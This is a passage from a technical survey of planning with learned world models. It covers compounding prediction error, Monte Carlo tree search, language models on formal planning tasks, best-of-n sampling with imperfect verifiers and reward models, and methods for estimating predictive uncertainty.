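Singh's study mainly aimed to reproduce LeWorldModel's results in TwoRoom, but it also tested whether better predictions lead to better plans. It compared three checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights), one from LeWorldModel's team and two that Singh had trained. In the table, a model that predicted that nothing moves would have a one-step error of 1. The agent had 50 actions to reach each goal.

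| | One-step error | Reached goals 25 steps away | Reached goals 100 steps away | Average final distance from the far goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier checkpoint | 0.83 | 78% | 54% | 40.5 |
| LeWorldModel's released checkpoint | 0.41 | 84% | 12% | 122.5 |
| Singh's corrected checkpoint | 0.12 | 94% | 20% | 116.6 |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 111.1 |

More accurate checkpoints reached near goals more often, but the least accurate checkpoint was the best on far goals by a wide margin. The other two reached more far goals than random actions did, but finished farther from the goal on average because they overshot. Tripling the number of actions raised the least accurate checkpoint's success rate to 80%, and the other two checkpoints' rates to only 14% and 26%.

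Each plan covered 25 actions in both tests, so compounding error over a longer rollout can't explain the reversal by itself. Singh suggests that a more accurate model makes the planner choose bigger movements, and that the planner's scoring penalises these too late, but didn't test this.

The experiment tested one task with one planner. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, and Singh's two checkpoints were each trained only once. The least accurate checkpoint also predicted from one past frame while the others used three, which might explain the difference. The gap on these 50 attempts is too large to be luck, since the released checkpoint failed at 23 far goals that the least accurate one reached, and reached only two that the least accurate one missed. But retraining could change the result. Earlier in the study, Singh found with high statistical confidence that goals in the same room were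 39 percentage points easier than equally distant goals in the other room, but this difference disappeared with the corrected checkpoint. Even if the planning result holds only for these checkpoints, it shows that choosing the model with the lowest one-step error can mean choosing a worse planner.

### Text models and a false fact

Language models can predict outcomes in words. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of predicting ten steps ahead. A recursive model describes the next state, reads that description back in, and repeats this ten times. The paper's alternative reads the current state and all ten actions at once and lists what each action changes. An ordinary program then applies the changes, so the model never reads its own predicted states.

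In CEO-Bench, a simulated company, the recursive model's score for predicting cash, subscribers and other figures fell from 92 out of 100 at one step ahead to 72 at ten, while the single-pass model's fell from 94 to 82. Repeating the latest known figures scored 90 at one step and 59 at ten, so the short-range scores give little evidence of whether a model has learned how the company works.

To see how an error spreads, Wang and colleagues added a false statement to the description of the current state, saying that the company was losing an extra $5,000 a week. With this error, the recursive model lost 11.1 points on average over the ten horizons. The single-pass model lost 5.4 points when tested after its first stage of training and 1.7 points when fully trained.

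Feeding predictions back in explains only part of the recursive model's larger losses. The recursive model already lost 8.0 points at the first step, before it had read back any prediction, while the fully trained single-pass model lost 3.0. By the tenth step the losses were 12.0 and 0.1, so the false fact kept doing damage in the recursive model, although the damage didn't grow steadily, and its effect faded in the single-pass model. The fully trained single-pass model had also received rewards for accurate intermediate predictions, which the recursive one apparently had not. The experiment measures only resistance to a false fact, but an agent's predictions also need to respond to true ones, and a model that ignored the statement would have been wrong if it had been true.

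In 2025, Yu Gu and colleagues proposed WebDreamer, a method for websites in which a language model suggests actions, predicts how each would change the page, and rates the results. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) finds that this kind of simulation adds little when the agent already has a tutorial for its task. In that paper's version of WebDreamer, the same language model did all three, so it may have had little to add to the tutorial, which contains facts about the software that the model might not know. The simulation also takes a lot of computation. To compare three actions, simulating each three times and two steps ahead, the agent makes up to 27 calls to predict pages and propose further actions, and requests 90 ratings, before it clicks anything.

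Language models can also imitate people to some extent. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model transcripts of long interviews with about a thousand people and asked it to answer a social survey as each of them would. It matched their answers 85% as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. But to plan, an agent needs to predict how people will react to its actions, which is different from predicting their survey answers.

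### What the remedies cost

Keeping rollouts short and starting each from a real recorded state can limit compounding error, a method that Michael Janner and colleagues popularized in 2019. The agent then depends on a value function for everything beyond those steps, and a good value function is also hard to learn. The method also needs real data from the states the agent's current policy reaches. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that only a changed policy visits, so some systems feed the new policy's experience back into the model.

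Long rollouts can work if they are repeatedly checked against the real environment. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes agents for a ten-hero battle game that trained on games of 1,400 time steps simulated by a learned model, then played well enough in the real game to count as a successful transfer. An early version of the model looked accurate on its original data but failed on games played by the new policy. The researchers therefore kept collecting fresh data and used about 38,000 real games to select policies. Still, no policy trained in the simulated games learned to defend.

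Replanning from the observed state after every action takes far more computation than following each plan to its end. Singh's planner carried out all 25 actions of a plan before making another. To make one plan, it tried 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. Each sequence took five predictions, one for every five actions, so each plan took 45,000 predictions. Replanning after every action would take 25 times as many predictions over the same 25 actions. Replanning also can't undo a harmful action, and it won't help if the model's predictions are wrong in the same way every time.

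A third approach uses two models with different time steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from researchers at Meta and several universities, trained a fine model to predict a robot arm's next moment and a coarse model to jump ahead by up to four seconds. To predict two seconds ahead, the fine model needed up to 16 steps and the coarse model needed one. On held-out robot data, the fine model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the coarse model was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds. The planner uses the coarse model to choose an intermediate goal and the fine model to find movements that reach it.

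The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 70% of attempts with both models, but in none of 50 attempts with the fine model alone. Smaller prediction errors explain only part of this improvement. The fine planner chose movements that brought the scene closer to the goal image, but picking something up first requires moving the scene further from that image. Hierarchical planning also reduced planning time by up to a factor of three in simulated tasks, though it requires a second model and its coarse goals can leave out details needed to control the hand.

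Designers can also train a model on its own rollouts. The Meta team's fine model has a second training term for this, where $F(a_{1:j}; z_1)$ is the model's prediction from the first latent state $z_1$ after $j$ actions:

$$\sum_{j=2}^{T-1} \big\| F(a_{1:j}; z_1) - z_{j+1} \big\|_1 .$$

The model learns to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. Song and Cai combine a similar term with limits on the model's sensitivity, and report that long rollouts became more stable with no loss of one-step accuracy. Training takes longer because the model has to produce whole rollouts. If the world is partly random, a model that gives a single prediction can also lower its long-range error by predicting a blend of the possible outcomes. Wang and colleagues avoid recursion with a single-pass model, but they first had to train it on examples written by a stronger language model. Without these examples,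 its average score dropped from 85 to 61.

### How far ahead the models are good enough

A hand-written simulator with exact rules, such as one for a board game, can predict any number of steps ahead, so the limit is how much the agent can search. Learned models give useful predictions for fewer steps, and how many depends on the task and the agent's other components.

In simulated control tasks and video games, the Dreamer agents do well with about 15 imagined steps and a value function. Dreamer 4 extends this to Minecraft, where its performance over longer stretches depends heavily on its training on recorded play. In measurements on a real robot arm, fine prediction works for about a second and coarse prediction for at least two seconds, which is enough to move a cup.

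The decline is clearer in a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, a planner with one model succeeded 84% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away, 55% at 50 steps and 17% at 75. With two models, the rates were 89%, 78% and 61%. So a learned model can be good enough for planning tens of steps ahead in a small, familiar world.

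For at least ten steps, the model's text predictions remain much better than guessing that nothing changes. However, Wang and colleagues did not test whether an agent that planned with their model would run its company better.

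## Experiments on searching for the best action

Even with a perfect outcome model, an agent can simulate only a tiny share of the possible plans, so it has to choose which ones to try. The sparse sampling algorithm described earlier tries every action equally often. Practical methods use most of their simulations on actions that look promising. This saves a great deal of computation, but the result then depends on how well the agent can judge which actions are promising.

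### Monte Carlo tree search

Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, in a program that played Go. The algorithm runs many simulations to build a tree of possible futures, with the current state at the root. In each simulation, it selects a path down the tree by taking the highest-scoring action at each state. When it reaches an action it hasn't tried there, it expands the tree by adding the state the model predicts. It evaluates the new state, either by playing random moves from there or with a learned value function. Finally, it backs up the result by updating the average value and visit count of every action on the path. When the simulations run out, the agent usually takes the root action with the most visits.

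The score has to balance actions that have done well so far against actions the search has hardly tried. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the version that the game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero use:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average value found for action $a$ in state $s$, $N$ is a visit count, and $\pi$ is the probability a learned policy assigns to the action. The second term is largest for actions with high probability under the policy and few visits. In MuZero, $c$ starts at 1.25 and barely changes over a few hundred simulations.

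Suppose a robot with a low battery can turn left or right. The value of a state is the estimated probability of reaching the charger from it. The learned policy assigns a probability of 0.6 to left and 0.4 to right. An untried action starts with an average value of 0.

| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Turn taken | Value of the new state | Averages afterwards (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
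| 1 | 0 | 0 | Left | 0.5 | 0.50, 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | Left | 0.1 | 0.30, 0 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | Right | 0.8 | 0.30, 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.23 | Right | 0.6 | 0.30, 0.70 |

The scores are tied on the first simulation, so the search follows the policy's preference and goes left. The second simulation goes left again, looks one state further, and finds something close to a dead end. That lowers the left turn's average enough for the search to try the right turn, which looks better. On the fifth simulation, the scores are 0.80 for left and 1.03 for right, so the search goes right again. If the policy had given the right turn a probability of 0.01, the search would have taken much longer to try it.

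### Cutting the width and depth of the tree

A Go player has roughly 250 legal moves in a typical position, so there are about $10^{12}$ possible sequences of five moves. A learned policy narrows the search by directing simulations to a handful of moves, and a learned value function makes it shallower by evaluating positions long before the end of the game. DeepMind's AlphaGo used both to beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

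AlphaZero, its successor, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It trained its policy to match how often its searches visited each move, and its value function to predict who would win. Each search therefore chose a move and produced a better training target than the policy alone could have. MuZero also learned the outcome model, training it to predict rewards, values and the actions its search chose.

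### Continuous actions

Tree search needs a finite list of actions, but a steering angle can take any value in a range. A designer can divide the range into a few levels, but a robot arm with seven joints and five levels for each has 78,125 possible actions at every step.

Engineers more often use sampling-based control. A common form is the cross-entropy method, in which the planner draws perhaps 500 random action sequences, simulates them all, and keeps the best 50. It then draws the next 500 from a normal distribution fitted to those 50, and repeats this several times. The agent usually replans after every action, which is called model-predictive control. In 2016 Grady Williams and colleagues used a related method to drive a small off-road car around a dirt track, simulating thousands of trajectories at once on a graphics processor.

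The method works poorly on long plans. A twenty-step plan for a seven-jointed arm consists of 140 numbers, and if each had to fall in the correct half of its range, about one random sequence in $10^{42}$ would work. Most tasks are less strict, but the repeated rounds help only if some early samples score better than others. In a task that gives no reward until the end, the early samples may all score zero. Fitting a single normal distribution can also fail. If some of the best sequences pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, their average runs into it.

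Learned policies and value functions help here too. TD-MPC2, which Nicklas Hansen and colleagues published in 2023, samples plans only three steps long, includes some proposed by a learned policy, and uses a value function to estimate the return after those three steps.

### Search during training and search afterwards

A program that trains its policy on the results of search may no longer need to search when it acts. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing search from different parts of MuZero. The eight tasks included two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board, and control of three simulated bodies. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of the full program.

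| Where MuZero used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead during training) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of searching came during training. Searching after training helped a little in most tasks but was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum. A search tree two steps deep was enough to train a reasonable policy, even in Go and Sokoban.

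Hamrick and colleagues then gave trained agents 625 search simulations per action instead of the usual 10 to 50. On the seven tasks other than Go, this lowered the median score by 4.7 points. Compounding error in the learned model was an obvious possible cause, so they replaced the model with the real simulator. The median was then only about 2 points above normal, so model error wasn't the main limit on these agents' performance.

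Another experiment suggests that the value function was a source of error. The researchers replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy and tries every action at one level before going deeper. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations were enough to try each action once and pick the one that led to the highest estimated value. This performed much worse than following the policy without any search. The value function had learned from states that the policy usually reached and was apparently unreliable elsewhere, so a search that tried every action could choose one because its value was badly overestimated.

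### How far model error limits the search

To isolate MuZero's outcome model, He et al. replaced the value function in the search with random rollouts inside the model. They tested MuZero on balancing a pole, landing a simulated spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. On each task, they compared the learned model with the true one, and search guided by the policy with search that treated all actions as equally likely.

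Without the policy's guidance, search in the learned model did poorly at balancing the pole and failed completely in the other two tasks. With guidance, it did better than the policy alone in the pole and landing tasks but gained much less than search in the true model. In Breakout it never beat the policy. Model error clearly limited what search could find in this set-up.

The less likely MuZero was to take a sequence of actions, the larger the error in the value its learned model predicted. So besides saving time, the policy keeps the search on plans that the model can evaluate more accurately. The drawback is that an unfamiliar plan may be excellent, and the agent cannot reliably discover this by search.

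The two studies' results are compatible because each relied on a different learned part to evaluate unfamiliar actions. In He and colleagues' experiment, that part was the model, and correcting it helped a lot. Hamrick and colleagues' agents still depended on a learned value function even when they had a perfect model. Both studies tested small or mostly deterministic tasks, so neither shows whether model errors or value errors matter more in larger, less predictable ones. Better search rules can also reduce the number of simulations an agent needs. Ivo Danihelka and colleagues later changed how MuZero selects actions to explore, and it learned to play Go well with only two or four simulations per move.

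### Language models on formal planning problems

Language models can write plans without a separate search program, but until recently they usually did this badly. Researchers test this ability on formal planning problems, which list the starting facts, the goal, and the conditions and effects of each action. In Blocksworld, for example, the goal is a certain arrangement of stacked blocks. These problems have no unknowns or chance events, so a program can check exactly whether a plan works.

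The established competitors are classical planners, which search through the possible states guided by a heuristic, a quick estimate of the distance to the goal. One old heuristic estimates this distance as if no action ever undid anything. It serves as a value function and needs no training. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found that it ranked problems almost in order of the length of their shortest solutions, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 over three kinds of problem.

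Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, compared language models with classical planners on 360 newly generated tasks of eight kinds. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and each planner had 30 minutes on one processor core. The researchers then replaced every name in the tasks with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

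| | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The lead of 11 tasks is small with only one attempt per task, and the language models used vastly more computation. But the change since GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, is too large to be luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names, which might have helped it. But across the four kinds of task that it never recognised, the number it solved fell only from 141 to 134, so memory can't explain most of its success.

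Weaker models depend much more on names. Debnath and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, on 40 Blocksworld problems that needed at most ten steps. It solved 27 with ordinary names and 16 when they renamed every action and relation. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a language model planning directly solved none of the problems with obscured names, while a 32-billion-parameter model combined with evolutionary search solved 74.0% of one such set and 78.7% of another.

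Models can also write longer plans than before. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), a classical planner's solutions averaged about 40 actions, while Claude Sonnet 3.5's plans averaged 17, of which 11 could be carried out. The models that Corrêa and colleagues tested produced several valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one by GPT-5 with 1,729 steps for an elevator delivering passengers.

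Plan length is a poor measure of difficulty, though. LAMA solved all 45 elevator tasks, with plans of up to 1,438 steps, because an elevator can fetch people one after another. It solved only 10 of 45 tasks in which robots paint floor tiles, and none of those plans was longer than 62 steps. The language models did best on tasks that can be solved by repeating a routine. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and built the goal from there, which works but can take many unnecessary moves. In Sokoban, where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, Gemini solved 15 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini also failed at 9 of the elevator tasks, so writing out a very long routine without a mistake seems to be hard in itself.

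These tests accept any valid plan, but an expected-utility agent needs the best plan or one close to it. Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plans. The tests also do not involve chance or hidden states.

### Many attempts and an exact check

If checking an answer is easy, a model can also search by answering the same question many times and keeping an answer that passes. Suppose each attempt is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts is right is

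$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and over 99.99% after 1,000. With a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, more attempts can't reduce the success rate.

A proof checker is close to this ideal, since it verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, although it doesn't check whether the original question was translated into that language correctly. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model released in 2025, proved 82.4% of a standard set of competition problems within 32 attempts each and 88.9% within 8,192. The success rate rises much more slowly than the formula suggests because $p$ varies between problems. Most of the problems still unsolved after 32 attempts have a very small $p$, and for some it may be zero.

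Repeated attempts can raise success at programming even more. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues had a model try to fix real software bugs and checked its fixes with unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The model produced a passing fix for 15.9% of the bugs when it had one attempt at each, and for 56% when it had 250.

### When wrong answers can pass

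Code can pass every unit test and still be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example in which a function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's version also converted them to whole numbers, and it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

If an attempt is correct with probability $p$ and wrong but passes with probability $f$, then an agent that keeps trying until something passes is right with probability

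$$\frac{p}{p+f}.$$

For $p = 0.2$ and $f = 0.05$ this is 80%, whether the agent makes ten attempts or ten million. Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming problems. They let models resample until a solution passed the ordinary tests, then checked the solutions with much longer test suites. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and several could not have matched a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited attempts.

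The best number of attempts was often small when wrong answers were penalized. When the penalty for accepting faulty code was four times the reward for correct code, all four models in this test did best with five attempts or fewer, even though making more attempts carried no penalty.

To see why, suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, and each attempt at one has a 0.8 probability of being correct and otherwise fails the tests. The other half are hard, and each attempt has a 0.01 probability of being correct and a 0.02 probability of being wrong but passing. A correct answer has a utility of 1, a wrong answer that passes has −4, and giving up has 0. The average utility per task is 0.37 with one attempt allowed, 0.41 with two, 0.19 with ten, and −0.61 with a hundred. After three failures, there is a 99% chance that the task is hard, so an answer that passes on a later attempt will probably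 be wrong. The agent should then give up, even though the tests are no worse than they were at the start.

The models in this study are old, and today's models would produce fewer false passes on such simple problems, but the ceiling still applies to any model whose wrong answers sometimes pass.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Many tasks have no test to check an answer, so developers train a network called a reward model to score answers, often using people's preferences as training data. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the agent writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Because the score estimates utility, picking the highest score favours answers whose utility is overestimated, as the optimizer's curse predicts.

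In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how much this matters. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As $n$ grew, the smaller model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The gain in the large model's score followed

$$d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log n-\tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

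where $d$ measures how far the selection moves the answers from what the model usually writes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the decline.

On this curve, the gain falls slowly after its peak. If it peaks at 100 answers, about three quarters of it remains at 10,000, and it doesn't disappear until about 5 million. Training a model to maximise the score can move its answers much further than picking from a list does.

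Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the turning point for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, those of wrong answers have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, and both are normally distributed. With few samples, the group with the higher mean usually contains the winner. With many, the more widely spread group does, because its extreme scores are higher. If correct answers score better on average but wrong ones vary more, the two are about level at

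$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With means 2 apart, this is about 3,000 samples if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, but only 35 if they differ by 0.75. A small change in the reward model can therefore make a previously safe number of samples harmful. With enough samples, the agent almost always picks a wrong answer.

Yano and colleagues tested whether real scores behave like this by applying six reward models to 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, and the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. As the number of samples grew, accuracy kept improving in some cases, levelled off in some and fell in others, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose quickly.

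They also tested a rule that estimates $n^\star$ from the scores alone and stops there, but always takes at least 32 samples. Where accuracy would have declined, the rule gave better results than the full number of samples and used less computation. It assumes that the group of answers with the higher average score is the correct one. This assumption is false if the reward model prefers a common mistake, and the error can't be detected from the scores. The language models they tested were small and several years old, so the sample counts may not apply to current models.

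### Where extra search pays

Extra search helps most reliably when both the rules and the test of success are exact, as in board games and formal proofs. It can also replace some training. Andy Jones reported in 2021 that programs playing the board game Hex could keep the same strength with a fifteenth of the search if they had ten times the training. But each further improvement from search tends to need several times as much computation as the last.

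In familiar control tasks and video games, the benefit of searching after training soon levels off because the policy has already learned most of what search would find. More training may be a better use of the computation. If the agent's situation changes, search with an accurate model can partly make up for what the policy lacks. Hamrick and colleagues tested this with agents trained on only a few mazes in a maze game. On new mazes, these agents performed well below agents trained directly on the new mazes, even when they searched with the real simulator.

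More search does harm when it reaches answers that a learned model, value function or reward model can't score accurately. The danger is greatest when a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, because more search can then lower utility even while it finds more correct answers. More elaborate search has the same problem. Ziru Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that tree search with language models clearly beat ranking a list of answers only when the evaluator was at least 90% accurate. To find out how much search is safe, a designer has to check some of the chosen answers by a stricter standard than the search used, as Stroebl and colleagues did with longer test suites.

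## Experiments on knowing how uncertain a prediction is

Search does harm when it relies on wrong predictions, so an agent needs to know how far off each prediction may be. Some of the error comes from chance in the world and some from faults in the outcome model. The error from chance is easier to estimate because repeated cases reveal it. If a hundred similar machines ran at 60 °C and ten of them failed, the records show the rough failure rate at that temperature. If no machine ever ran at 90 °C, the records don't show the failure rate there or how wrong a guess might be.

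The same is true of a neural network that predicts both a value and a margin of error. Training corrects the margin only where there are data, so elsewhere the network may give a narrow margin because it learned one from the training cases.

### Scoring probabilities

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. In the earlier example, one machine in ten is faulty. A forecaster who gives every machine a 10% chance of being faulty is perfectly calibrated but can't identify which machine to repair. A forecaster who uses the alarm is also perfectly calibrated, and gives a probability of 1/3 when it sounds and 0.014 when it is silent.

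The Brier score, where lower is better, separates them. The first forecaster scores 0.09 and the second 0.07. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score has three parts. If a forecaster states probability $p_k$ in a share $n_k$ of cases, the event happens in a fraction $f_k$ of those cases, and it happens in a fraction $f$ of all cases, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k n_k(p_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k n_k(f_k-f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + f(1-f).$$

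Both forecasters have zero miscalibration and a last term of 0.09. The forecaster who uses the alarm gains 0.02 from resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones.

Forecasts with nearly the same score can lead to decisions of very different value. Suppose the second forecaster rounds 0.014 down to zero. The Brier score gets worse by only about 0.0001. But if a missed fault costs 10,000, the correct policy is to repair every machine. An agent that believes the rounded forecast doesn't repair the silent ones, which raises its average cost from 90 to 118 per machine.

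### Bayesian mixtures

A Bayesian agent can represent model uncertainty by keeping several outcome models, each with a weight. Its probability for an observation $e$ is

$$\xi(e)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(e),$$

where $\nu(e)$ is the probability under model $\nu$ and $w_\nu$ is that model's weight. Bayes' rule then raises the weights of the models that predicted the observation well. Such an agent might give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads because every model says 50%, or because it is split between a model that says 100% and one that says 0%. One toss settles the second case and tells the agent nothing new in the first.

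Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI extends this idea by averaging over every environment that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) replaces the set of all programs with prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of experience from the most recent bits.

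A tree can use anything from none of the recent bits to a fixed maximum number, and with a maximum of five there are 458,330 possible trees. The agent doesn't need to go through them one by one. It stores counts at each node of a single large tree, where a node stands for one pattern of recent bits. If zeros followed the pattern $a$ times and ones followed it $b$ times, the node's simple estimate for another one is $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$. Let $P_{\text{simple}}$ be the probability that such estimates give to everything seen after that pattern. The mixture's probability at the node is then

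$$P = \tfrac12 P_{\text{simple}} + \tfrac12 P_0 P_1,$$

which gives half the weight to stopping at this pattern and half to looking one bit further back, where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the same quantities for the two longer patterns. The result at the root is exactly the Bayesian mixture of all 458,330 trees, and each new bit changes only six nodes.

The agent then chose actions by Monte Carlo tree search. It came close to the best possible reward on eight small problems, although it had to learn their rules as it went. In the problem with the tiger behind one of two doors, reaching that level took 25,000 steps of experience, followed by 25,000 simulations (about 10 seconds) for each action. In a version of Pac-Man with a partly hidden maze and about $10^{60}$ states, the agent learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

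Veness and colleagues also prove that if the true model starts with weight $w$, the expected squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$ over all time. For a weight of one in a million, the total is at most 13.8 however long the agent runs, so it can make only a limited number of serious mistakes. The guarantee is not useful if no model in the set is close to the truth. Veness and colleagues write that their agent could not realistically cope with images or sound. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, a 2023 paper, calls the fixed set in such approximations "an irreducible source of error" and proposes adding models over time, which requires someone to think of them.

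Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested several agents of this family in small mazes with a hidden source of reward. Even a six-by-six grid whose squares are either empty or walls has about $7\times10^{10}$ layouts, too many to hold in memory. They therefore gave the agent either a map with only the reward's location unknown, or separate probabilities for each square. Planning was inefficient even in these small worlds, because many of the search's simulations followed plans that went round in circles. In most tests the search looked only six steps ahead.

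The same experiments show why an agent should distinguish chance from model uncertainty. Agents rewarded for seeing anything they had considered improbable stayed beside a dispenser because its random output never became predictable. An agent rewarded for how much an observation changed its weights ignored the dispenser and, in the example shown, explored over 90% of the maze.

### Ensembles

Neural networks have too many possible settings for an exact mixture. In 2017 Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed a simpler method, the deep ensemble, which trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes how it separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If network $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, the total variance is

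$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

The second term represents model uncertainty. Training makes the networks' predictions similar where data are plentiful, but they can differ where data are scarce.

Kurtland Chua and colleagues built this into a planner called PETS in 2018. PETS proposes action sequences using the cross-entropy method, simulates each one many times with different networks from the ensemble, and averages the rewards. If four networks predict that a plan will earn 10 and the fifth predicts a loss of 40, the average is 0, so PETS prefers a plan that all five value at 5. Averaging makes the search less likely to choose a plan just because one network overestimates its reward. On a simulated running task, PETS matched a leading method that has no outcome model, and needed only about an eighth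 as much experience.

Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the networks share. Suppose five networks have typical errors of 10, with a correlation of 0.9 between any two. Their predictions then typically lie only about 3 from their average, while the average itself is typically off by 9.6. Such correlations arise easily because the networks usually have the same design and training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated networks produce low uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

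Tests under distribution shift, where new cases differ from the training data, suggest that disagreement between models works better as a warning of error than as a measure of it. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) used ensembles of neural networks to predict El Niño in a simulated warming climate. Disagreement between the networks reliably rose as their predictions got worse, but their estimates of the uncertainty due to chance became less reliable. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), agreement between image classifiers predicted which classifiers would do well on unfamiliar images, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on one data set where they had become badly calibrated.

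Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven engineering data sets. The tests used familiar cases, a skewed selection, and cases outside the training conditions, such as concrete older than any tested specimen. Each method gave a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. On the hardest cases, the ranges from the 11 methods that always gave an answer contained it only 40% to 75% of the time on average, and no method was consistently better than the rest. Ensembles correctly ranked their predictions from more to less reliable, but their ranges were too narrow. A planner could therefore use disagreement among an ensemble's models to avoid doubtful plans, but not to calculate how likely a disaster is.

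Ensembles also multiply the computation needed for training and prediction. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) says this often makes them impractical for large pre-trained models. Versions that need less computation can work well. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), an ensemble whose members share most of their weights beat a full ensemble on every measure of uncertainty for one of three shifted data sets, though the ranking varied between data sets.

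### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a range around the output of any model, without assuming that the model is good. To get 90% ranges, an engineer runs the finished model on 99 new cases, sorts the sizes of its errors, and takes the 90th smallest as the margin for future predictions. If the next case comes from the same source as these 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it falls within the margin at least 90% of the time.

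This guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose half the calibration cases are easy and half are hard, and the margin covers 99% of the easy ones and 81% of the hard ones, or 90% overall. If nine in ten new cases are hard, coverage falls to 83%, and if nine in ten are easy, it rises to 97%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes both coverage that is too low and coverage that is too high. A planner causes a similar problem because it searches for plans with unusually high predicted values, which aren't a random sample of the plans on which the engineer measured the errors.

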